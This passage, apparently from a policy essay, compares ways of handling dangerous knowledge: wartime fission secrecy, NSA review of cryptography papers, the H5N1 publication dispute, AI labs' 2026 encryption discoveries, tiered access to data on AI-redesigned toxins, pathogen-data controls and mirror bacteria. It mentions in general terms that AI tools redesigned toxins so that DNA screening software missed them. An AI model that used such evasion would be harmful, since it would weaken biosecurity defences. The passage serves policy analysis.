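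Flerov's inference was strong because physicists had published roughly a hundred papers on fission in 1939, or about eight a month. Suppose he expected only one a month from American laboratories, appearing at random times. The chance of seeing none in a particular month would be e^−1, or about 37%, so a month's gap would not be surprising. The chance of seeing none for a year would be e^−12, or about six in a million.

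That calculation rules out only chance. The physicists might have moved to radar, as many had, or the war might have interrupted everyone's research. Working from a library, Flerov couldn't rule out either explanation, but he turned out to be right.

Flerov's letter wasn't Stalin's only warning. Soviet spies had reported on the British bomb project in autumn 1941, and it is hard to say how much the letter influenced the September 1942 decision to resume Soviet uranium research. Still, Breit's committee had hidden American physicists' findings much better than the existence of their research. From 1942 the army took over and used compartmentalisation instead of requests to authors.

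### The NSA and the professors

For most of the Cold War, the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had little competition from universities. This changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. The next year three researchers at MIT developed RSA, a practical system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

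In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that its cryptography meetings might break weapons export law. The IEEE told its authors to take responsibility for themselves. At a symposium that October, Hellman presented work in place of two of his graduate students because Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily. The government did not prosecute anyone.

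In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order, the kind of order the patent office had used in the Second World War. After protests from his university and in the press, the government lifted it within about two months.

Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, had suggested that the government might need legal power over some cryptography papers, but he wanted a calmer arrangement and was willing to talk first. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members came mainly from universities and scientific societies, and included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's top lawyer.

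In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial of prior review, in which authors would send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The NSA would ask for changes if it saw a security risk and explain why as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. An author who lost the appeal could still publish.

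Davida, the only dissenter, argued that the NSA hadn't demonstrated the harm it feared, that foreigners would publish similar work anyway, and that restrictions would drive good researchers away from a subject that banks and ordinary citizens increasingly needed. He had a personal grievance, but he was right about foreign publication. Cryptography conferences were soon drawing researchers from many countries, so a review scheme limited to willing Americans covered a shrinking share of the field.

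Some prominent cryptographers sent in their papers, and the NSA seldom objected. Many others ignored the scheme. It seems never to have ended formally; people just stopped submitting during the 1980s. A paper could also get out even when an employer agreed to withhold it. In 1989, the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by its employee Ralph Merkle, one of the two students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. Somebody passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

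Prior review stopped almost nothing, so it probably did little harm and can't have protected much. Its main use may have been to end a quarrel without a law that both sides would have regretted, because public cryptography later became the basis of secure commerce on the internet. It also left a public written record of the group's rules and Davida's objections to them.

### Two papers on bird flu

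The influenza dispute began only after the experiments were finished and one of the scientists had talked about them. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. The US government had paid for the work. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

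H5N1 rarely infected people, but it killed many of those it did infect. Lewis and colleagues cite 860 laboratory-confirmed cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal. They give the fatality rate as 58%, but their figures work out to 53%. Even 53% is probably too high for all infections, because people with mild cases seldom get tested. By comparison, the 1918 influenza killed about 2.5% of the people it infected and at least 50 million in all.

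The government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. According to a statement that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued on 20 December 2011, the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. In its own explanation, published in January 2012, the board said that its members had agreed unanimously to limit the details. Lewis and colleagues write that the board recommended against publishing the papers, but it opposed publishing them only as written.

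The distinction matters because the papers' conclusion and their technical details carried different hazards. The conclusion, that H5N1 could become contagious between mammals, was an idea hazard and had been circulating since the Malta conference. The mutations and methods were data hazards. By December the board could limit only the spread of the data, and newspaper readers around the world had already learned from the dispute over its advice which experiment to worry about.

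Laboratories tracking flu needed the same details. The mutations in Fouchier's virus all existed in nature, though not together in one strain, and laboratories that knew which mutations they were could look for them in samples from birds and patients. The government therefore promised to set up a secure way to share the omitted details with people who had a legitimate need for them.

### Why nobody could share the missing details

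The promise was very hard to keep. Somebody would have had to choose the recipients from flu laboratories, health ministries and vaccine makers in dozens of countries, and then trust them all not to pass the details on. American law was another obstacle. Export rules largely exempt research that anyone may read, but information shared with a chosen few can lose this protection, so it could be legally risky to send one laboratory in Vietnam a paper that would be legal to publish. Documents the government holds may also be open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

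Restricting the findings also posed a diplomatic problem. The two teams had worked with viruses that originally came from patients in Indonesia and Vietnam. In 2011, after years of argument, countries had agreed that those supplying flu samples should share in the benefits. Withholding the findings from some of those suppliers would have looked like a breach of that agreement.

In February 2012 the 22 participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly and that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full. Most of the participants were flu experts, so people who stood to gain from the research had a large say. But nobody who disagreed with them produced a working system.

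The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Members had heard new evidence about the value of the mutations for surveillance, and Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air didn't die of it. The government had also just announced a new policy for overseeing such research. The board's original compromise depended on sharing the details selectively, and since there was no way to do that, the board had to choose between publishing them and withholding them from everyone.

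In a letter that soon leaked, one board member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had picked the agenda and speakers to produce the result they got. The board's change of mind alone can't show whether he was right, because either reassuring facts or a one-sided briefing would have led to it.

Unlike the Americans, the Dutch government could require an export licence. It told Fouchier that he needed one to send his revised paper to *Science*, arguing that European rules on dangerous goods also cover the technology for making them. He objected that basic research was exempt but eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April. A court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish.

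Kawaoka's paper appeared in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June. The review had delayed publication by about half a year and removed nothing of importance. In January, flu researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the arguments over publication remain largely unresolved. They would rather have funders and scientists consider the hazard before the experiment, when a decision not to proceed draws no attention.

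### The weaknesses found in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI did have some of that advantage, since they were testing unreleased models and nobody expected a paper. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces their private talks with the Trump administration to the summer. The two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, they hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

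The secret held for months, but by late November rumours were spreading that an AI company had broken a major code. On 29 November, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that no public evidence confirmed a practical break. The new group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, has 21 members from universities and companies in several countries. It advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people affected. Unlike the NSA under the 1981 scheme, it doesn't ask authors to submit their papers.

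On 2 December the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their discoveries had prompted the warning. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

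So far this looks like ordinary responsible disclosure, but on an unusually large scale. The finders told someone who could act, the public learned what to do, and the method stayed secret. The companies' statement omits what worries many cryptographers.

### The reported pause

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. A Reuters story of 7 December, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who say that Google had paused too. One of them says that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October.

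The same sources describe proposed rules that would go well beyond a pause. People in the AI industry would need a government clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find cryptographic weaknesses. Reuters couldn't establish whether the government meant these as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

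On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports, saying it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The joint statement of 5 December neither confirms nor denies a pause. But according to Geo News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that who sees such work, and when, was a decision "that the government correctly has decided they get to make". His remark suggests that the arrangement wasn't purely voluntary, though it doesn't prove that the agency asked for a complete stop.

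VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that in some ways this is "like a secret regulatory regime". He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, without naming any, and that nobody has fully explained why it keeps this quiet. He broadly approves of the government's approach, calling it smart and proactive. But a company whose model the government rejects in secret can't easily appeal to public opinion, and its competitors can't learn what the standard was. By contrast, the professors of 1981 knew the rules, could appeal to a committee and could publish regardless.

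The pause may also cause delay. One of the Reuters sources puts the delay at nearly two months for Anthropic and notes estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If a rival kept working throughout, a 60-day delay would use up two-thirds of a 90-day lead. This calculation is crude because the estimates compare models in general rather than their skill at cryptography, and because American models kept improving in the meantime. But it shows why a pause that would have been trivial in 1981 could matter now.

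Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't, because nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". The other Reuters source said that the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who could then no longer see it themselves.

### Goldwasser's distinction

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, accepts part of the NSA's case. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and researchers. She thinks people who find a threat to a system in use should disclose it carefully, especially when engineers need time to understand and repair it. But she distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing discovery itself.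 People trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure which codes are safe. She also doesn't think anyone can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories.

Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, and the company would benefit from wider use of cryptography. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her view that slowing research won't stop adversaries in a statement where they avoid saying whether they had slowed their own research.

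The strongest reply to her is that AI has made discovery and misuse harder to separate. In 1981, misusing a dangerous paper still took an expert who could read it. If a company now trains a model that finds new attacks, the model itself is a hazard, because a thief who copied it wouldn't need the paper. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. Better security for the models would address this fear more directly than a pause, but it takes time, and a government might reasonably want there to be less to steal until that security is in place.

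The two companies' experience gives her some support. Each found weaknesses separately in recent months, though they haven't said whether the weaknesses were the same. If they were, a third laboratory might find them soon, and silence would keep them hidden for months rather than the ten years that Bakerlee and Alexanian imagined for a biological weapon.

### What outsiders can check

Anybody can read the NSA's advice and judge whether it is sensible. Anyone who connects to a website can find out which encryption method it offers, and outsiders can use this to check whether many of Anthropic's and OpenAI's public systems have moved by mid-2027, as promised. They can also test whether commercial models refuse to help with new attacks.

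The joint statement doesn't name the affected systems or say how much weaker they are, so outsiders can't check its central claims that the threat is not immediate and that the companies reported it promptly. The date of the discovery matters to anyone whose messages must stay secret for years, because an eavesdropper can record them today and decrypt them when a method becomes available.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has provided a partial check. After the NSA briefed the centre, its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms currently in use (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). He has the expertise to judge and no obvious reason to promote two American companies. But he heard about the discovery from the NSA, and a close ally's agreement is weaker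 evidence than an independent test.

Outsiders drew at least one wrong conclusion from the silence. On 30 November Anthropic had published a quantum attack on certain lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. The attack would need an impossibly large quantum computer, so it is not a threat at present. When the NSA issued its warning two days later, Otto presented the lattice work as the reason. The companies later said the two were unrelated. The confusion could have led people to delay adopting the new standards. The lattice papers are a reason to have slightly less confidence in those standards, while the withheld weaknesses are a reason to adopt them quickly.

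### Silence that people noticed, and silence that they didn't

The lattice papers also show how a small hint can reveal a secret. Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title before publication so he could later prove he had known the title. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws uses the same technique. But a hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson 2026) describes how Michael DeBono used two AI models to try plausible titles until one matched the hash.

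If the title had eight uncertain parts with ten likely choices for each, there would be 10^8 possibilities, and an ordinary computer could test them all in under a minute. A long, detailed description of a flaw is much harder to guess, and Hoskinson could have protected even a short title by adding a string of random characters before computing the hash.

When readers of his blog asked Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, what he knew, he refused to lie. He said he was almost certain there was something to the rumours, and critics called him irresponsible. Anyone who tells a secret to experts who habitually answer questions puts them in this position. Even a refusal to comment is informative if the person usually comments freely, much as Flerov learned from the silence of physicists who usually published. Aaronson couldn't see why Anthropic didn't release the paper once the rumours began,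 given that it posed no imminent danger.

The warning of 2 December was a deliberate hint. It revealed to any capable adversary that weaknesses existed and that AI could find them, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. Geo News reports that bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price, and that Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to newer encryption. The government couldn't have prompted those moves without risking the fall in price. Somebody has to tell defenders when they must act, and thousands of organisations replacing their encryption at once would have made people curious even without an announcement.

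Keeping the graphite measurement secret was much easier because only a few people knew it, no German reader was expecting that paper, and nobody outside the project had to do anything differently.

A similar case in cryptography lasted longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974 its designers had discovered a powerful way of attacking such codes, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had strengthened the standard against it. The NSA, which already knew of the technique, asked them to keep it secret, and they did until two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it about sixteen years later. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the story in 1994.

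During those years outsiders could see the standard's carefully chosen tables of numbers, but IBM wouldn't explain the choices. Many suspected that the NSA had planted a secret weakness in them. The tables actually made the code stronger, though critics were right that its key was too short. Other designers, who had never heard of the attack, kept inventing codes without a defence against it. A Japanese team published one called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir's technique broke it.

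## Sharing with some people under set rules

The designers of FEAL might have avoided their mistake if someone had told them about differential cryptanalysis in confidence. Sharing information with a few people under agreed rules is an alternative to both silence and publication. Anthropic shared a tool this way in Project Glasswing, and other groups have tried it with ideas, conversations and data. Any such arrangement needs rules for who may know, who decides, how someone who is refused can object, and when the restriction ends. Most of those tried so far have clear rules for the first two but weak rules for the others.

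### Conjecture's secret, private and public projects

Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in London in 2022, published its internal policy on information hazards partly so that outsiders could shame it if it broke the rules. The policy covers only discoveries that would help others build human-level AI sooner. People can make such discoveries by accident while studying how to make AI safe.

The company labels each project secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. Private information may go to a loosely defined group, such as the whole company or another research organisation. Each secret project has a document listing everyone who knows the secret and any facts they have agreed to share more widely. One coordinator, initially the chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to everything.

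Conjecture justifies the lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95^30, or about 21%. By the same reasoning, a secret that only five people know has about a 77% chance of staying secret. The rules are meant to prevent accidental leaks, and the company doesn't expect them to stop a spy.

It is much easier to make a project secret than to open it up later. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. To make a secret project private, the coordinator and every member must agree. To make it public, every member must agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. If a project has eight members and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting, at least one will object about 57% of the time. Secrecy also has no end date. The company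 reviews the policy every quarter, so people can regularly ask whether a project still needs to be secret, but nobody has to justify keeping it secret.

When Conjecture published the policy, it was still looking for the trusted outsiders, which left most of the power with the coordinator. If members disagree about sharing a secret with someone, he decides, and he can veto even a unanimous choice. He also decides whether a leak was deliberate, and the company dismisses anyone found to have leaked deliberately. If he is the suspect, his deputy decides. Someone he refuses to admit may never learn that the project exists, and so can't object.

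Conjecture's policy is better on honesty. It doesn't cover information that is merely embarrassing, so staff can't cite it to protect the company's reputation. An employee who is asked directly should admit to withholding something and explain why. Newcomers to biosecurity and donors to MIRI often couldn't get such an answer. Conjecture wrote these rules for its own staff and put them into use, but published them too early to report how well they worked.

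### What a discussion group may talk about

A reading group has no coordinator or access lists, and some of its members may have only just met. Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance for such groups therefore relies on a list of topics that seem safe and on members correcting each other.

The list includes how antibiotics work, the organisms that governments developed as weapons in the twentieth century, and the bird flu and mousepox papers. Bakerlee and Alexanian checked the list with some experienced colleagues. They wanted to give newcomers examples to discuss without worrying.

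Most of the items are well known or too general to help an attacker much. For example, a group may mention that someone could in theory design a biological weapon to target a particular person, but it should not discuss how. It may discuss how well language models explain the classic biological weapons, but it should be more careful about discussing whether they can invent new ones. That advice dates from May 2024, and the models have improved enormously since then. A list like this needs regular revision because topics can become more or less dangerous.

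If a conversation drifts towards something hazardous, Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest four ways to respond:

- Interrupt openly. Groups should agree at the start that anyone may do this.
- Reframe the discussion around a historical case, or around the question that would actually change somebody's decision.
- Change the subject without explaining, if an explanation would draw attention to the hazard.
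- Do nothing at the time, and perhaps speak to the person or the facilitator afterwards.

They stress kindness because everyone makes mistakes, including them. A speaker who is interrupted learns that there was a problem, and a reframed question gives the group something useful to discuss. Quietly changing the subject is safer if the idea is dangerous, but the speaker learns nothing and may raise the same idea with another group.

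The guidance has no procedure for cases where two people have thought about the risk and still disagree. Bakerlee and Alexanian admit that they have no good general advice for these cases, apart from consulting the list and being patient. BlueDot Impact has used the guidance in its course, but nobody has published a comparison of groups with and without it.

### The hotline and the forum

*How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* proposes a hotline and a secure forum. Newcomers could text a trusted person on the hotline at any time to ask whether something was hazardous and where, if anywhere, they could discuss it. The forum would be moderated and open only to vetted people. At least one reader of the post supported the forum.

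Neither the hotline nor the private forum seems to have been built, although a private forum could exist without being publicly known. The closest thing to the hotline is the contact form in the 2024 guidance, though sensitive details have to wait for a more secure conversation. That may work well for someone planning a paper, but it is less useful to a facilitator who needs an answer before the discussion continues.

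Even if a hotline received 200 questions a year, answering them at half an hour each would take only 100 hours. Agreeing on who should answer would be harder, since senior people disagree about what is hazardous. Whoever answered would also become another gatekeeper.

A forum keeps discussions in writing, so a single stolen password could expose years of them. Conjecture, by contrast, tells its staff to share secrets by word of mouth and keep them out of writing where possible. A forum would be safer for subjects that are sensitive but not dangerous in themselves, such as how to choose between two well-known defences. Those are also the subjects on which newcomers most need to hear experts disagree.

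### Redesigned toxins and the IBBIS committee

Managed access is most developed for data. In late 2023, researchers preparing a case study for a workshop found a weakness in the software that DNA companies use to check orders. In computer studies, AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that the software no longer recognised them.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) described the problem in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began. *When AI Meets Biology*, by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, explains the delay. The team borrowed a practice from computer security, where people who find a new flaw keep it confidential until there is a fix. They worked privately for ten months with partners, including DNA companies,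 to study the weakness and improve the software. They published only after companies around the world had adopted the improvements.

Some risk remained, because the improved software still missed about 3% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. The team asked government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts what to publish. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could repeat the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint.

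The team published the paper but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then checks that the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Approved users sign an agreement suited to the material they receive, which includes a promise not to pass it on.

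The arrangement also has to last, so Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. *Science* accepted the plan. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

The US government promised this kind of channel for the H5N1 details but could not set it up. The researchers in 2025 had an easier problem. The people who most urgently needed to know worked at a fairly small number of companies, not at disease laboratories all over the world, and those companies had the improved software before publication. A private nonprofit can also set its own rules without an international agreement.

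Microsoft's account doesn't describe an appeal for rejected applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply and only one means harm. If the committee catches such a person 90% of the time and wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants, it will turn away about 50 honest people, and about 98% of the people it refuses will be harmless. The committee might still be right to be strict, because one mistake could do great harm, but a second review would help many people, and few of the people reviewed would be dangerous.

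IBBIS can release the material when the risk subsides, but Microsoft gives no date and doesn't say who will decide that it has. Microsoft's account appeared within days of the paper, so it has no figures on how many people applied or how long they waited. Publishing those figures would reveal nothing about the toxins and would make it much easier to tell whether the committee is doing a good job.

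### Grading the data that trains AI

IBBIS controls material from a single study. In 2026, several groups proposed similar controls for whole classes of data, because an AI model trained on information about dangerous viruses might help someone design one. More than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls at a 2025 conference, held 50 years after the Asilomar meeting where biologists agreed on rules for early genetic engineering.

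*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels. Level 0 would contain the vast majority of the data and have no restrictions. The next level would cover general information about viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The highest would cover data on viruses from families that could cause a human pandemic, if the viruses have been altered in ways that make them spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better.

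The proposal has some experimental support. The developers of two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain virus data out of the training, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Some of the same authors then gave Evo 2 extra training on viruses that infect humans, and it improved. Leaving out data therefore limits what a model can do, but anyone who has the data can add it later. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore concentrate on newly created data that AI developers don't yet have, since a rule can do little about sequences that thousands of laboratories already hold.

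For the most sensitive data they favour a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved researchers can run programs on data they cannot take away. Someone checks the results before they leave the system. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, including OpenSAFELY in England, but the systems are not yet used for very large AI training runs. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside, since it could reveal what it had learned.

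Bloomfield and colleagues also list ways to catch misuse. A data provider could log every use, look for unusual downloads or plant fake records that no honest user should need. Some of these measures could harm the research they protect. For example, a fake record has to be realistic enough to deceive a thief, so an honest scientist might mistakenly base a study on it.

The plan gives one clear condition for ending a restriction. If a pathogen causes a large, continuing outbreak, governments should lift the controls on data about it, because rapid sharing then saves lives. This is sensible, but governments could hardly restore the controls afterwards, since people would have copied the data. Until the outbreak began, the controls would also have applied to scientists who could have prepared for it.

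The levels may be in the wrong order. The order depends on the assumption that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous to release than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some models already predict how well a virus will reproduce from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if such predictions work in general. They call for systematic tests in which researchers train models with and without each type of data.

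The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC 2026) argued in an April memo that the US government should build shared infrastructure for managed access. American biological data is scattered across systems that don't work together, so a secure common system could give honest researchers more access than they have now. Scientists usually give something up under managed access, and they are more likely to accept it if they get better data in return.

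Others would control the AI tools themselves. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, set out an approach for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. NTI's next steps are to define risk tiers for models and develop a platform to demonstrate managed access, so this too is still mostly a plan. Money may be a serious obstacle. A university laboratory can post a model online and do no further work on it, but to manage access it has to check users and maintain a service for years, with little academic credit for either.

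### The warning about mirror bacteria

Researchers can also tell only a small group about a danger at first and tell everyone later. The best recent example is the mirror bacterium, an organism that doesn't exist and would probably take at least ten years to build. Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove, and life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

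Some biologists had hoped to create mirror cells. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was working towards a mirror cell but changed course in 2023 after studying the risks in detail. She and others then examined the danger in private with specialists in immunology, ecology, plant disease and biosecurity.

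On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala, published a warning in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. They thought mirror bacteria might evade much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants, and might spread widely because few natural predators could attack them. They recommended that nobody create them, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe.

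The authors wanted other scientists, funders and governments to examine their findings and discuss what to do while there was still time. The case for going public was unusually strong. The people most likely to build a mirror bacterium in the next few decades were well-meaning biologists, who could not avoid a danger they hadn't heard about. Scientists had also discussed mirror cells openly for years, so silence would have hidden only the reasons for caution. Lewis and colleagues compare dangerous knowledge to a puzzle, and many of the hardest pieces of this one were still missing, so a terrorist who read the report could not have done much with it.

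The timing was also much better than in the H5N1 dispute, which began only after the experiments had been done. Publication still carried an attention hazard, because a government with a large weapons programme might remember the idea. The authors accepted that risk for the chance to stop the work before anyone had invested heavily in it.

Some critics thought the danger too remote and speculative to justify restrictions. Others worried that a ban on mirror organisms would spread to useful research on mirror molecules. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image versions of enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 for continuing the molecular work.

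Scientists debated the warning at meetings in Paris in June 2025 and Manchester that September. Few people defended building a mirror bacterium, and the debate shifted to how close to building one researchers should be allowed to get. Much of it concerned the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror drugs cheaply but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells.

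During the private stage, the group chose whom to consult, and a biologist who would have disagreed had no way to object. Once the group had published, critics could examine every step of its reasoning, which they can't do when biosecurity advocates ask people to trust a hidden threat model. But the critics joined late and faced 38 experts who had already agreed among themselves. The group might have settled the problem of the mirror ribosome more easily if it had brought in more people who made mirror molecules for a living.

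### Who signs for a secret

The mirror-life authors had no standard procedure to follow. Atanda and colleagues, whose disclosure framework appeared in October 2025, mention mirror life as one of the subjects that RAND has to make decisions about and that existing US rules didn't suit, because those rules centred on listed pathogens. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a procedure for AI safety in July 2026. The differences between these plans and the arrangements already in use are mostly about what happens after someone has imposed a restriction:

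| Arrangement | Status | Who decides | How to challenge it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture's internal policy | Used in the company | Project members and the coordinator | Members can object to the coordinator | No set date |
| Redesigned toxin data at IBBIS | In use since October 2025 | A committee of biosecurity experts | No appeal described | When the risk subsides |
| RAND's disclosure framework | Trial runs on RAND's own projects | The research centre's leaders | No outside appeal | No set date |
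| Navaie's procedure | Proposed | A committee with an unaffiliated reviewer | Review by a fresh committee | A date or condition fixed at the start |

RAND's plan is easy to use. The lead researcher submits the project proposal with a short form that typically takes under 30 minutes to fill in. A longer form, which takes about an hour, is due within eight weeks of the start and no later than the project's midpoint. The team repeats both forms at the end, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard. A researcher who foresees no hazard can skip most of the questions, so harmless projects move quickly. But the researcher may be the person least likely to notice a problem, and the plan relies on the centre's leaders to catch the mistake.

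The leaders can call in a review board with outside experts, but they choose when to do so and don't have to follow its advice. Atanda and colleagues describe this board as independent, but it is independent only in the opinions it gives. A researcher who thinks the leaders have suppressed a harmless result can only ask those same leaders to reconsider.

They acknowledge a weakness in the scoring. The lowest likelihood category can include chances of both 0.01% and 1%. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the first means 100 expected deaths and the second means 10,000, yet both would get the same score. They therefore recommend direct calculation for unlikely but very severe events, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

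Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, is more concerned that researchers will use hazard as an excuse to withhold information. Navaie would send each restriction to a committee of at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the knowledge was proprietary, but it would still need a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe.

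The committee would have to complete and sign a justification with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how and on what scale.
2. How plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether a milder measure would work, such as removing some details or sharing with vetted people.
4. Which of four levels of disclosure applies, from full publication to delayed release.
5. A date or condition for considering wider release.

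If any part were missing, the committee would have a reason to reject the restriction. A public log would record the restriction's level and end date, the general type of material withheld, and the names of the people who signed. Anyone could then object that the restriction was too broad, that it had passed its end date, or that the committee was too close to the researchers. A new committee would review the challenge, and at least half its members must have had no part in the first decision.

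Nobody has yet reported using this procedure. Navaie tested a related scoring system on eight published papers and found that the scores were fairly consistent, but this shows only that people can grade papers in a similar way. In a separate pilot, he found that none of ten AI alignment papers cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small and he did the coding alone, but the result suggests that outside review would be a big change for the field even where nobody is hiding anything.

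Allowing appeals releases more harmless findings, but also more dangerous ones. Suppose that a committee wrongly restricts 20% of harmless findings and wrongly releases 5% of dangerous ones, and that someone challenges every restriction. If a second committee makes independent mistakes at the same rates, only 4% of harmless findings stay restricted, but the share of dangerous findings released rises from 5% to almost 10%. In practice the committees would share some members and many assumptions, so appeals would release fewer findings of both kinds. The rules could require a larger majority to lift a restriction on the most dangerous material, since nobody can take it back once it is released.

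The challenger is also at a disadvantage because the public log omits the first part of the justification, the threat model, which is often the most hazardous thing in the file. Someone who wants to argue that the threat model doesn't support the restriction has to guess what it contains. The new committee can read it, though, and rejected newcomers to biosecurity usually don't get even that much review.

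Naming the people who sign gives them a reason to be careful, but a spy could also use the names to decide whom to approach. The log itself might attract attention, as the missing fission papers attracted Flerov's. Conjecture, by contrast, preferred that people who didn't need to know should not even learn how many secret projects existed. Atanda and colleagues suggest a milder kind of openness, in which institutions publish overall statistics or anonymous summaries of their decisions. A yearly total would reveal much less than an entry for every secret, but nobody could use it to challenge a particular decision.
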